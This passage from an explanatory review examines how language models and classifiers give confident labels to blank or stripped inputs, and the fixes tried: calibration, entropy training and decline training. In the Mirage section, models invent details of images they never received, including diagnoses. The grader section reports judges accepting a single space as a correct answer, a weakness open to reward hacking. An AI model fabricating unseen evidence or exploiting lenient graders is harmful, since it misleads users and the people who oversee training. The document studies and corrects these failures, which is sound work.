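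Taking the root without dividing creates a different bias. Once a model has written "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain, so "Business & Finance" gets a high average whatever the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense added the opening sentence of *A Tale of Two Cities* to a list of sentiment labels and gave Llama a glowing product review. With the root alone, the Dickens sentence was the most likely label, at 0.41, because the model could predict most of its words. Division alone gave it 0.99. With both, it got 0.04 and "very positive" got 0.81.

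They estimated the label preference from five strings: the empty string, a single space, "N/A", the mask token and "Lorem ipsum". With five examples in the prompt, their method beat the next-best one by 6.9 to 8.8 macro-F1 points across five models. The largest gains came on datasets with many long labels.

On the two datasets with the fewest labels, however, their method did worse than no correction. For Llama 3.1 8B, AG News fell from 83.8 to 78.0, and SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades, fell from 42.3 to 38.2. They argue that five examples can show every label in these datasets, so the model needs no further adjustment. Results in their appendix suggest another cause. When they kept the root but estimated the preference from real texts instead of the five strings, AG News stayed at 83.8 and SST-5 rose to 49.5. The prompts still contained five examples, so the content-free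 strings probably caused much of the loss.

### Whether any string is content-free

Zhao and colleagues found that many content-free strings can be used to correct for a model's label preferences. With one example in the prompt, film-review accuracy was 66.5% without correction. It rose to 74.2% with "N/A" as the content-free input, 72.9% with the empty string and 79.3% with a run of random letters. The word "the" helped least, at 69.1%. The strings produced different corrections, which suggests that they did not all measure the same preference.

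Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that "N/A" is not a neutral input. When they used it to correct GPT-J, an open model, on three sets of reviews, the model chose Positive slightly too often. Repeating "N/A" several times made this bias worse, while the same number of random English words caused none. "N/A" has its own associations in the text a model learns from, even if someone who writes it in a review box is perhaps unlikely to be pleased or angry.

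They also identified a source of label bias that placeholders don't reveal. On a set of tweets that people had marked as hateful or neutral, GPT-J showed no preference between the labels when given random English words. Given random words from the tweets, it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two labels were almost equally common in the data. The random words made no statement, so the vocabulary alone was enough to produce the label. A ticket router may have the same weakness. A fragment such as "hi, my account" could get a confident label even though its words appear in every department's tickets.

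Domain-context calibration replaces the placeholder with a string of random words from the unlabeled texts, as long as the average text, and averages the results over 20 such strings. It improved macro-F1 by an average of 20% for GPT-J on 24 datasets. Its advantage over contextual calibration was especially clear for text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. On three sets of tweets, with an instruction in the prompt, that model scored 64.1 without correction, 56.7 with contextual calibration and 68.1 with domain-context calibration.

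Correcting with random words also fails when the task compares two texts. The earlier example of a model that leaned towards "yes" because both the question and the sentence were "N/A" comes from *Batch Calibration*, which also reports accuracy on that task. A smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 was 81.2% accurate without correction, 56.9% when corrected with placeholders and 65.6% when corrected with random words. The paper's own method, also called batch calibration, instead averages the model's scores over a batch of real, unlabeled texts and removes that average from each text's scores. This raised accuracy to 82.5%, and about ten texts were enough for a good estimate.

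### Whether equal scores are the right target

These corrections assume that all labels are equally common. Contextual calibration replaces the model's preference with an equal prior. If a company knows that 60% of its tickets concern billing, it can multiply the corrected scores by its base rates and rescale them to sum to 1.

Batch calibration makes a stronger assumption, because its average reflects the content of the texts as well as the model's preference. Suppose 90% of a company's tickets concern billing and an unbiased router gives Billing an average score of 0.9. If a ticket scores 0.85 for Billing and 0.15 for Technical, the correction divides each score by its label's average, 0.9 for Billing and 0.1 for Technical. After the results are rescaled to sum to 1, Technical has the higher score at 0.61, although the original scores were right.

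*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the preference from about 100 questions with known answers, chosen so that every answer is equally common. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, this raised the accuracy of the base Llama 3.1 8B model (before instruction training) from 59.0% to 87.9%, compared with 70.8% for contextual calibration.

On four-choice exam questions, contextual calibration lowered the same model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points. The model had only a mild preference among the letters A to D on real questions, so there was little to correct. It evidently had a preference on content-free inputs that it didn't have on real questions.

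A correction based on a measured preference also rarely transfers well to another prompt or model. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections estimated for one prompt to another prompt, and corrections estimated for one model to a related model. In each case, only about 10% of the transfers kept at least 80% of the benefit. A developer who edits the prompt or upgrades the model therefore has to measure the preference again.

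### Label bias in newer models

GPT-3 in 2021 had not been trained to follow instructions. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests of 12 open models, larger and instruction-trained versions usually had less label bias. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to about 91% of the yes-or-no story questions, although the correct answers were split evenly between yes and no. The instruction-trained version did so for about 63%.

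Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models on 279 tasks and found that instruction training made accuracy more even across labels but often moved the labels' average probabilities further from equal. They interpret this as more confident predictions on some labels than on others. For near-empty inputs, this matters more than the more even accuracy, because the complaint about "Billing, 0.91" is about the number as well as the label.

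They also found that contextual calibration made label bias substantially worse in the instruction-trained models, and suspect that these models rarely see placeholder strings during training. Their alternative is to remove each example from the prompt in turn, ask the model to label it, and average the scores with equal weight for every label. With eight or more examples, this worked better than calibrating with either placeholders or random words.

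Majority-label bias seems to have weakened. In Reif and Schwartz's two-label tasks with eight examples, an uneven mix of labels made little difference unless one label had at most one example. But some prompts are that uneven. The ticket-routing guide described earlier prints three examples, all with the same label.

A more direct test gives a model a list of labels and no reason to choose any of them, which is close to what happens with a blank ticket. Satla and Nagaraj (2026) ran this test in *Labels, Sources and Routes* on 59 versions of commercial and open models, sending each request 50 times. They used labels such as "ZK" and "RV", which they told the models had no meaning, as well as ordered labels and familiar words. Choices were uneven in 743 of 1,053 combinations of model, task and label set. One version of Cohere's Command picked "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared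 in the list. xAI's Grok 3 picked whichever label came first all 50 times.

No choice was wrong in that test, and Satla and Nagaraj treat an even split as a reference point, not as the correct answer. They also asked 41 model versions real questions under different labels, and measured how many more answers changed than when they repeated the question unchanged. The difference was 6.7 percentage points in one group of models, 11.8 in another and 0.7 in a third. The groups differed in both models and settings, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Labels hardly affected the third group's answers to real questions, but that gives little indication of how those models would respond to a blank one.

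Label bias can also favor a catch-all category. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compared the labels that language models and people gave to 500 Bengali social media posts. The models gave the topic "Other" to an average of 357 posts, compared with 291 for people. They also marked only a quarter as many posts sarcastic as people did, and a fifth as many hateful. The models may have misunderstood some of the Bengali sarcasm, and the comparison can't separate such misreadings from a preference for certain labels. Still, the results suggest that a router with an "Other" department might send blank tickets there, which would be less harmful than sending them to Billing.

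Correcting for label preferences is harder when a model writes out its reasoning before the label. The reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so the label's probability mostly reflects the conclusion the model has already written. Dividing by the label's probability for a blank input then no longer isolates a fixed preference, because the model reasoned differently about the blank input.

### Blank texts after the correction

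Contextual calibration improves the labels of texts that contain evidence, but the classifier still labels texts that contain none. If the blank input is the same string the developer used to measure the preference, the corrected probabilities are all equal. Software that picks the highest probability typically breaks this tie by returning the first label in the list.

Averaging over several strings usually means that the empty string doesn't get exactly equal scores for the labels. Suppose a model scores "N/A" 0.618 Positive, the empty string 0.70 and the hidden-word marker 0.60. The average is about 0.64, and dividing the empty string's scores by the averages leaves it 0.57 Positive, which is much less confident than before. A developer could withhold labels whose corrected scores are nearly equal, but the method doesn't include such a rule.

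Batch calibration may not reduce the confidence on empty inputs at all. If a router favors Billing only when a ticket is empty, its average scores over real tickets can already be equal across the three departments. Batch calibration then has nothing to correct, and an empty ticket that scored 0.91 for Billing still scores 0.91.

The corrected probabilities also don't necessarily match accuracy. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) point out in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* that these corrections aim at accuracy, not at well-calibrated confidence. Zhao and colleagues' formula applies softmax to the divided scores, whereas the worked example rescaled them to sum to one. Both methods choose the same label, but for a review that GPT-3 scored 0.99 Positive with the earlier prompt, rescaling gives a confidence of 0.98 and softmax gives 0.83. Neither figure has been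 checked against how often such labels are correct.

Dhar and colleagues built a small network, CalibFormer, to estimate the chance that a label is correct. It uses how well the model predicted each labeled example in the prompt, and how confident the model was, to adjust the confidence for the new text. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the average expected calibration error from 12.2% to 4.5%. But CalibFormer receives only the model's two highest label probabilities for the new text. With the same prompt, an empty ticket and a detailed complaint about an invoice will therefore get the same confidence if they produce the same two probabilities.

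## Confident answers after the evidence has been removed

Label bias appears when a model receives a blank text from the start. Researchers have also taken an input that a model answers correctly and deleted parts of it until a person could no longer answer. If the model's confidence stays high throughout, that confidence doesn't reflect how much evidence remains.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, named this procedure input reduction. They wanted to see which words a prediction depends on, so they deleted the words that seemed to matter least:

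1. Record the model's answer to the full text and the probability it gives that answer.
2. For each word, estimate how far the probability would fall without it.
3. Delete the word with the smallest fall.
4. Run the model on what is left. If the answer is the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability of the original answer $y$ given the text $x$, and let $x_{-i}$ be the text without its $i$th word. The importance of that word is then

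$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}).$$

A word's importance is negative if deleting it makes the model more confident. Testing every deletion requires running the model once per word, so Feng and colleagues used a faster estimate based on how sensitive the probability is to small changes in each word's numerical representation. They also explored up to five candidate deletions at each step, which helped them find the shortest possible texts.

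The researchers tested three tasks, shortening one part of each input and leaving the rest intact. In SQuAD, a reading test, they shortened the question and kept the paragraph that contains the answer. In SNLI, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, they shortened the second sentence. In VQA, a set of questions about photographs, they shortened the question and kept the photograph. Each model was built for a single task and was much smaller than today's language models.

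In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gives Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

This result was typical. The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words in SQuAD and VQA, and the shortened sentences averaged 1.5 words in SNLI. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the model has only one text to work from.

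They tested people on 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. One group saw the full inputs and another saw the shortened ones. On the reading questions, the average score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. Accuracy on the photograph questions fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. For SNLI pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7%, but for contradictions it fell only to 60.6%. People had no clear preference between the shortened texts and texts of the same length with words deleted at random.

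A confidence of 0.91 is too high for the input "did", because many different questions could be cut to that word. A person could ask when Astor invested, or how much, and a model that answered "Colorado Springs experiments" each time with a confidence of 0.91 would be wrong on most of them. The shortened examples don't reveal this overconfidence, because the models had answered the original questions correctly and the procedure never let the answer change. Accuracy on these examples was therefore perfect, and a confidence of 0.91 measured on them alone is too low.

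Input reduction also looks for fragments that keep the model's answer unchanged, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary fragment gets a confident label. But it does show that such fragments exist for most inputs, and that the procedure can delete the decisive word very early. Another SQuAD paragraph names the practice sites of both Super Bowl teams, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The procedure deleted "Broncos" first. Without that word, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence in where the answer begins rose from 0.90 to 0.92.

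### Why the confidence stays high

Feng and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the models' training. Training raised the probability of the correct answer on complete, sensible examples. It never rewarded the models for spreading probability across answers when the input made no sense, so they didn't learn to lower their confidence on such inputs.

A competing explanation is that the models had trained for too long, which can push probabilities towards 0 and 1 without improving accuracy. Feng and colleagues checked this by repeating the procedure on versions of the reading model saved after each round of training. The early versions behaved in much the same way, so stopping training sooner would not have solved the problem.

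Some of the confidence may have a statistical basis that people can't see. The people who wrote SNLI's second sentences left patterns in their wording, and other researchers had shown that a model can learn to predict many of the labels from those sentences alone. A single surviving word may therefore be evidence for a label within that dataset. This would help explain why shortened sentences found with one model led a model of a different design to the same label 81.3% of the time. Developers can't rely on these patterns outside the dataset, because the patterns reflect how its writers worked.

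### Training a model to be uncertain

If the cause is a gap in the training data, a developer can fill it with shortened texts and train the model to be uncertain about them. Feng and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy, which is

$$\mathbb{H}(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

for the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ of $K$ labels. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and highest when every label has the same. The hypothetical router's output for a blank ticket, 0.91 for Billing and 0.045 for each of the other two departments, has an entropy of 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10.

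Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on every training example and collected the results in a set $\tilde{\mathcal{X}}$. They then continued training the model to maximize

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x} \in \tilde{\mathcal{X}}} \mathbb{H}\bigl(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\bigr).$$

The first sum rewards confidence in the correct answer on ordinary examples, and the second rewards uncertainty on the shortened ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. It was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

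The extra training hardly affected accuracy on full inputs, which went from 77.4 to 78.0 on SQuAD, stayed at 85.7 on SNLI and went from 61.6 to 61.5 on VQA. Input reduction also had to stop sooner, so the average shortened SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The question about Tesla became "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People scored 51.6 on the new shortened SQuAD questions, up from 31.7, and 51.9% on the VQA ones, up from 40.6%. The gains on SNLI were small, and accuracy on its neutral pairs fell slightly.

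The choice of shortened texts mattered. Training on texts of the same length with randomly deleted words did not increase the length of the questions left after shortening. This comparison measured how far a text can shrink before the answer changes. Training with random deletion might still help with blank inputs, which can be found without a search.

Maximum entropy also isn't always the right target, because it pushes the model towards equal probabilities. A company that knows how often its blank tickets fall into each category should train the model towards those frequencies or towards abstention.

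### Questions about missing images

Whereas the SQuAD experiments removed the question, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the evidence, which was an image. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images to leading models of late 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

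On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported the number on a Texas license plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. GPT-5 also scored the responses, counting a description as confident if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

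How often the models answered confidently depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. When the researchers added an ordinary instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models answered confidently 90–100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence, much as a router's prompt implies that a customer has written something. In the companies' own chat apps, the models noticed the missing image more often, but this difference mostly disappeared when the message stated that it had one attachment.

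Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. Many responses said "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", so it probably produced more diagnoses than an accurate prompt would have. But a clinic could send a very similar prompt if an image upload failed.

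The skew towards disease resembles the error of using a base rate from the wrong population. Medical images in books and online collections often show disease because normal scans are rarely worth publishing. A model that answers as if it had been given a typical published image will therefore report disease more often than a doctor would find it among patients who photograph a mole.

### Correct answers without the image

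A confident answer about a missing image can still be correct. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard tests and found that four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and 43.8% without them.

The questions themselves evidently contain a lot of information. To find out how much, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions and answers with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same collection, it outperformed every leading image model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Since the model had no access to the images, it must have learned which answers tend to go with which questions.

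They then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects, better with it in five and equally well in two. They suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the added sentence also asked the model to write a reason for its answer, so the warning may not account for the whole difference.

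*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that some of these answers come from patterns in the question's text and others from the model's internal representation of an image that isn't there. The evidence comes from probes of the models' internal activity. If this is right, removing predictable questions from the training data would reduce the first kind of answer but not the second.

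### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a mathematical version of the argument that training is to blame. Standard training minimizes the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer, and let $H(A \mid Q)$ be the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model overall, by

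$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

the information that the image adds to the question.

The training penalty for ignoring an image can be small. Suppose the answer to one type of question is "no" in 95% of the training examples, and the image always determines the answer. A model that ignores the image and gives "no" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.20, compared with zero for a model that reads the image perfectly. If the answers were split evenly between yes and no, the average loss from ignoring the image would be 0.69. Training on predictable questions therefore does less to push a model to use the image.

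A second part of the argument applies directly to blank inputs. Ordinary training data doesn't contain questions with missing images, so the loss is the same whatever the model says about them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)\,dv.$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the missing image and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the probability the model assigns to each image $v$ given the question. The formula is an assumption about what models do, but the point about the loss doesn't depend on it and also holds for text. If a company trains a router only on tickets that contain a message, the training loss doesn't depend on what the router does with a blank ticket.

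The method adds the missing cases by pairing each training question with four images: its own, an all-black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model first learns to match questions with their images in a separate training stage. It then learns to answer when given the right image and to decline in the other three cases.

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models, some of them several times with different random seeds, and tested each of the 15 trained versions on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models answered as if the image were valid for 45.0–88.2% of the blank and wrong images. After training, the range was 2.9–18.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the rate on blank images fell from 73.9% to 0.4%, averaged over four training runs. The rate on wrong images from the same field fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%.

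OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the responses. A check against human labels showed that it found nearly all the unsupported answers but also flagged many responses that people considered acceptable, so the true rates of unsupported answers are probably lower, both before and after training.

The training also increased false abstention, which means declining to answer when the image is valid. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, with individual runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. The spread was wider for InternVL3-8B, another open model, where two runs that differed only in random seed declined 6.2% and 44.3% of valid questions. The second run was better at spotting blank and wrong images, but its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%. A developer who repeats this training therefore has to measure false abstention after each run.

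Further tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B show which training examples produced the benefit and which produced the cost:

| Training examples | Unsupported answers, blank image | Unsupported answers, wrong image from the same field | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 22.2% |
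| Valid images, with refusals of unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 0.4% |

After training on valid images alone, the model answered all questions about blank images, up from 72.4% before. Fine-tuning on complete inputs can evidently remove whatever caution a model had. Fine-tuned text classifiers may be at risk too, because their training data usually contains few or no blank texts.

Adding blank images eliminated the unsupported answers about them, and false abstention stayed at zero. The full method's false abstentions came from adding the wrong images, which a model can recognize only by comparing the image with the question. This is encouraging for text classifiers, since a blank ticket is as easy to recognize as a black image. A fragment such as "hi, my account" is more like a wrong image, because the right response depends on whether its content is enough to determine the label.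 Training a classifier to decline fragments may therefore make it also decline some short texts that do contain enough information.

The model in the last row of the table learned to decline unanswerable questions about valid images but still answered 91.2% of questions about blank ones. Refusal training therefore has to include examples that lack the same thing real inputs will lack. The wording of the refusal made little difference, and randomly chosen wrong images worked about as well as carefully chosen ones.

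### Graders that accept blank answers

A model that grades answers is a classifier with two labels, correct and incorrect. It usually receives the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. Researchers use such graders to score tests and to decide which answers to reward when they train other models. A blank answer should be easy to grade as incorrect, because it can't match the reference.

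Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often graders mark a blank answer as correct. The general-purpose models all received the same prompt, which told them to output "NO" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The table gives the false-positive rates for a single space as the answer. The first two columns cover questions from many subjects, and the other three cover mathematics.

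| Grader | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 82.9% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 25.5% | 35.9% | 29.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 17.2% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 3.9% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 56.2% |

On the first set of questions, LLaMA3-70B accepted the single space 76.8% of the time, GPT-4o 9.4% and Claude 4 never. But Claude 4 accepted more than half of the blank answers on MATH, so a developer who tested only the first set would miss the problem. These graders returned only a verdict, so the figures measure how often they made the error, not how confident they were.

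High accuracy on ordinary answers did little to prevent these failures. On VerifyBench, a set of human-graded answers, Claude 4 was 95.0% accurate and GPT-4o 94.2%. Evaluators have to test blank inputs separately, as with the router whose overall calibration looked almost perfect.

### Why removing the question helped

Removing the question from the prompt reduced the errors in mathematics. With only the answer and the reference to compare, Qwen2.5-72B had a lower false-positive rate for an answer consisting of a single space, which fell from 89.0% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 70.0% to 0.9% on MATH.

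Zhao, Liu and colleagues suspect that large models tend to solve the question themselves. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes worked out its own solution and compared it with the reference answer. If the model solves the question correctly, the two match, so it outputs "YES" without judging the answer it was supposed to grade. Without a question to solve, the model has only the blank answer to compare with the reference.

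The explanation fits the mathematics results but not all the others. On NaturalReasoning, removing the question lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted blank answers only from 57.2% to 51.3%. Removing the question can also make grading harder, since two differently worded answers may be equivalent only as answers to that question.

A later experiment also found that seeing the question can make a grader less accurate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) predicted that a judge without access to the source text would do worse if the question were also removed. Instead, the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, rose from 0.645 to 0.790. The test did not involve blank answers, so it supports the broader idea that a question can distract a grader but not the specific explanation about solving the question.

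### Training graders on truncated answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a new kind of wrong answer to a grader's training data. They started with 160,000 graded answers and sampled 20,000 of the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each, and they kept only the first sentence, which typically describes the approach without carrying it out. They labeled all 20,000 truncated answers as wrong, then trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data.

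After training on truncated answers, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted a single space at most 0.1% of the time on every set of questions. The 32-billion-parameter model accepted it 3.9% of the time on NaturalReasoning and at most 0.2% elsewhere. The truncated answers were full sentences, but what the models learned from them also applied to answers with no words.

Ordinary training on graded answers had already prevented many false acceptances, especially on MATH. Before any training as a grader, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted a single space as a correct answer 23.8% of the time on MATH and 17.1% on NaturalReasoning. A version trained only on the original 160,000 answers accepted it 0.2% and 11.5% of the time. The truncated answers mainly helped on general reasoning, where they eliminated the remaining false acceptances.

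The repair had little effect on normal grading. Zhao, Liu and colleagues measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.91 without the truncated answers and 0.90 with them. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on VerifyBench but rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on its harder version. The loss in performance was smaller than in the image experiments, probably because an answer that stops after one introductory sentence is easy to tell from a complete one.

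### Newer graders and scoring code

Some newer graders accept far fewer empty or meaningless answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested graders on 14 kinds of such answers to 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model released in 2026, accepted essentially one kind. xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of the problems.

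Graders vary in how lenient they are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders, concludes that they tend to accept answers, but it also describes AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A low false-positive rate on blank answers is therefore not enough to recommend a grader, because one that rejects nearly everything would also have a low rate.

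In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash was 94.8% accurate with a basic prompt and Claude Sonnet 5 was 96.8%. All 13 of Gemini's errors were lenient, compared with one of Claude's eight. These figures are for answers in general and can't substitute for a test with blank answers, given how little overall accuracy revealed about GPT-4o and Claude 4.

Ordinary code can make a similar error. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the programs that score models' replies on image tests. In one example from MMAD, an industrial inspection test, the question was whether a part was defective, and the options were "Yes" and "No". A model replied that the object was a nail. The scoring program picked the option spelled most like the reply, which was "Yes", and marked the reply correct.

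Hasan and Lwowski checked 110 MMAD replies that did not give an option letter. By human judgment, the model had committed to an option in only 23% of them, but the program scored 72% as correct. Treating every such reply as a non-answer would also have caused errors, because 17% gave the right answer in words. One model's accuracy on the whole test was 52.2% under one of these rules and 74.1% under the other.

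### What the rest of the prompt can justify

These experiments all remove the part of the input that should decide the answer and keep the rest. They differ in how well the remaining input can justify an answer.

Even without the image, a question can be strong evidence about the answer, as the text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions shows. A model given only the question "Is there a fracture?" may therefore be right to assign "no" a high probability, just as a router can be right to report a high base rate for a blank ticket. But the question can't justify saying that the X-ray shows intact ribs, because the model never received the image.

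The paragraph in a SQuAD example also provides some evidence about the answer. A reader given the paragraph about Tesla and the word "did" might guess that the question is about how Tesla spent the money, since that is the most surprising fact in it. People scored 31.7 on such questions, which suggests that guesses like this sometimes work, but not often enough to support a confidence of 0.91.

High confidence is appropriate when a grader labels a blank answer "incorrect", even if the question is easy and most students get it right. Abstaining would be a less serious error than accepting the answer. A router, however, is right to abstain on a blank ticket.

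These experiments don't measure overconfidence directly. Feng and colleagues measured confidence but held accuracy fixed, while Asadi and colleagues measured accuracy but judged confidence by whether a response expressed doubt. The experiments are strong evidence that models answer when they should ask for the missing input, but weaker evidence of how far a probability such as 0.91 is from the right one.

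A router's prompt can also contain evidence when the ticket is blank, such as a stated base rate. Three examples with the same label would be weak evidence about the base rates if they were drawn at random from the company's tickets, but no evidence if a developer picked them to illustrate the format.

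## Closed label lists and output formats that force an answer

Software that scores only the permitted labels discards every other reply, so it can return a confident label even when the model would otherwise have replied that the text is blank.

Suppose a chat model receives the router's prompt with an empty ticket and gives replies such as "The message is empty" a total probability of 0.96. The three departments share the other 0.04. Software that permits only the departments divides each of their probabilities by 0.04 so that they sum to 1.

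| Reply | Model's probability | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| "The message is empty" | 0.960 | not permitted |
| Billing | 0.030 | 0.75 |
| Technical | 0.008 | 0.20 |
| Account | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The log then shows "Billing, 0.75". The division kept the model's slight preference for Billing and removed the reply that was correct.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call the total probability of the permitted continuations the feasible mass, $\alpha$. They measure how far the restriction moves the output from the model's own distribution as $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 0.01 when $\alpha$ is 0.99 and 3.2 when it is 0.04. A developer who records $\alpha$ beside each label keeps some of the information that the restriction removes. But a low $\alpha$ doesn't prove that a text was blank. A chat model may also give the labels little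 probability because it tends to start with "Sure" or "This ticket". The value is more informative when compared with $\alpha$ for ordinary tickets under the same prompt.

Taking a model's most probable option letter as its answer can hide a refusal, at least in older models. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six models 414 survey questions about public issues and compared that letter with the answer in the full written reply. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the two disagreed on as many as 66.2% of the questions, often because the written reply declined to answer. The figure was 13.3% for the largest Llama 2 model, so disagreement is probably less common in current models, which follow formats better.

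### Restricting one token at a time

The division above requires a score for every complete label. Constrained decoding works while the model is writing. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that can't lead to a permitted output to zero, and rescales the rest. If $p(z)$ is the model's own probability for a label $z$ of $T$ tokens, and $\alpha_t$ is the feasible mass at step $t$, the label's new probability is

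$$q(z) = \frac{p(z)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t}.$$

Simple renormalization divides every label's probability by the same number, while constrained decoding divides each label's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step in generating that label. A label can therefore gain probability just because its first token also starts a common reply that isn't on the list.

Suppose a model that sorts messages into "Urgent" and "Not urgent" receives a blank message. Its answer starts with "Not" half the time, but almost all of those answers are "Not enough text", and only 1% of them are "Not urgent". Its answer starts with "Urgent" 2% of the time.

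| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.02 | 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| Renormalized over whole labels | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Constrained token by token | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Constrained decoding allows "Not" because the label "Not urgent" begins with it, and then allows only "urgent" to follow. A correct abstention that starts with "Not" therefore becomes the label "Not urgent" with 96% confidence, while simple renormalization chooses the opposite label.

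Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical example in *The Parser Already Knows*. A model finds all 32 strings of five binary digits equally likely, and the rules permit 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Each permitted string should get a probability of 1/17, but constrained decoding gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that an exact method would weight each candidate token by the chance that the model will then complete a permitted output. Calculating that chance usually takes too much computation, but a developer with a short label list can avoid the problem by scoring every label in full. If every label is a single token, constrained decoding and full scoring give the same probabilities.

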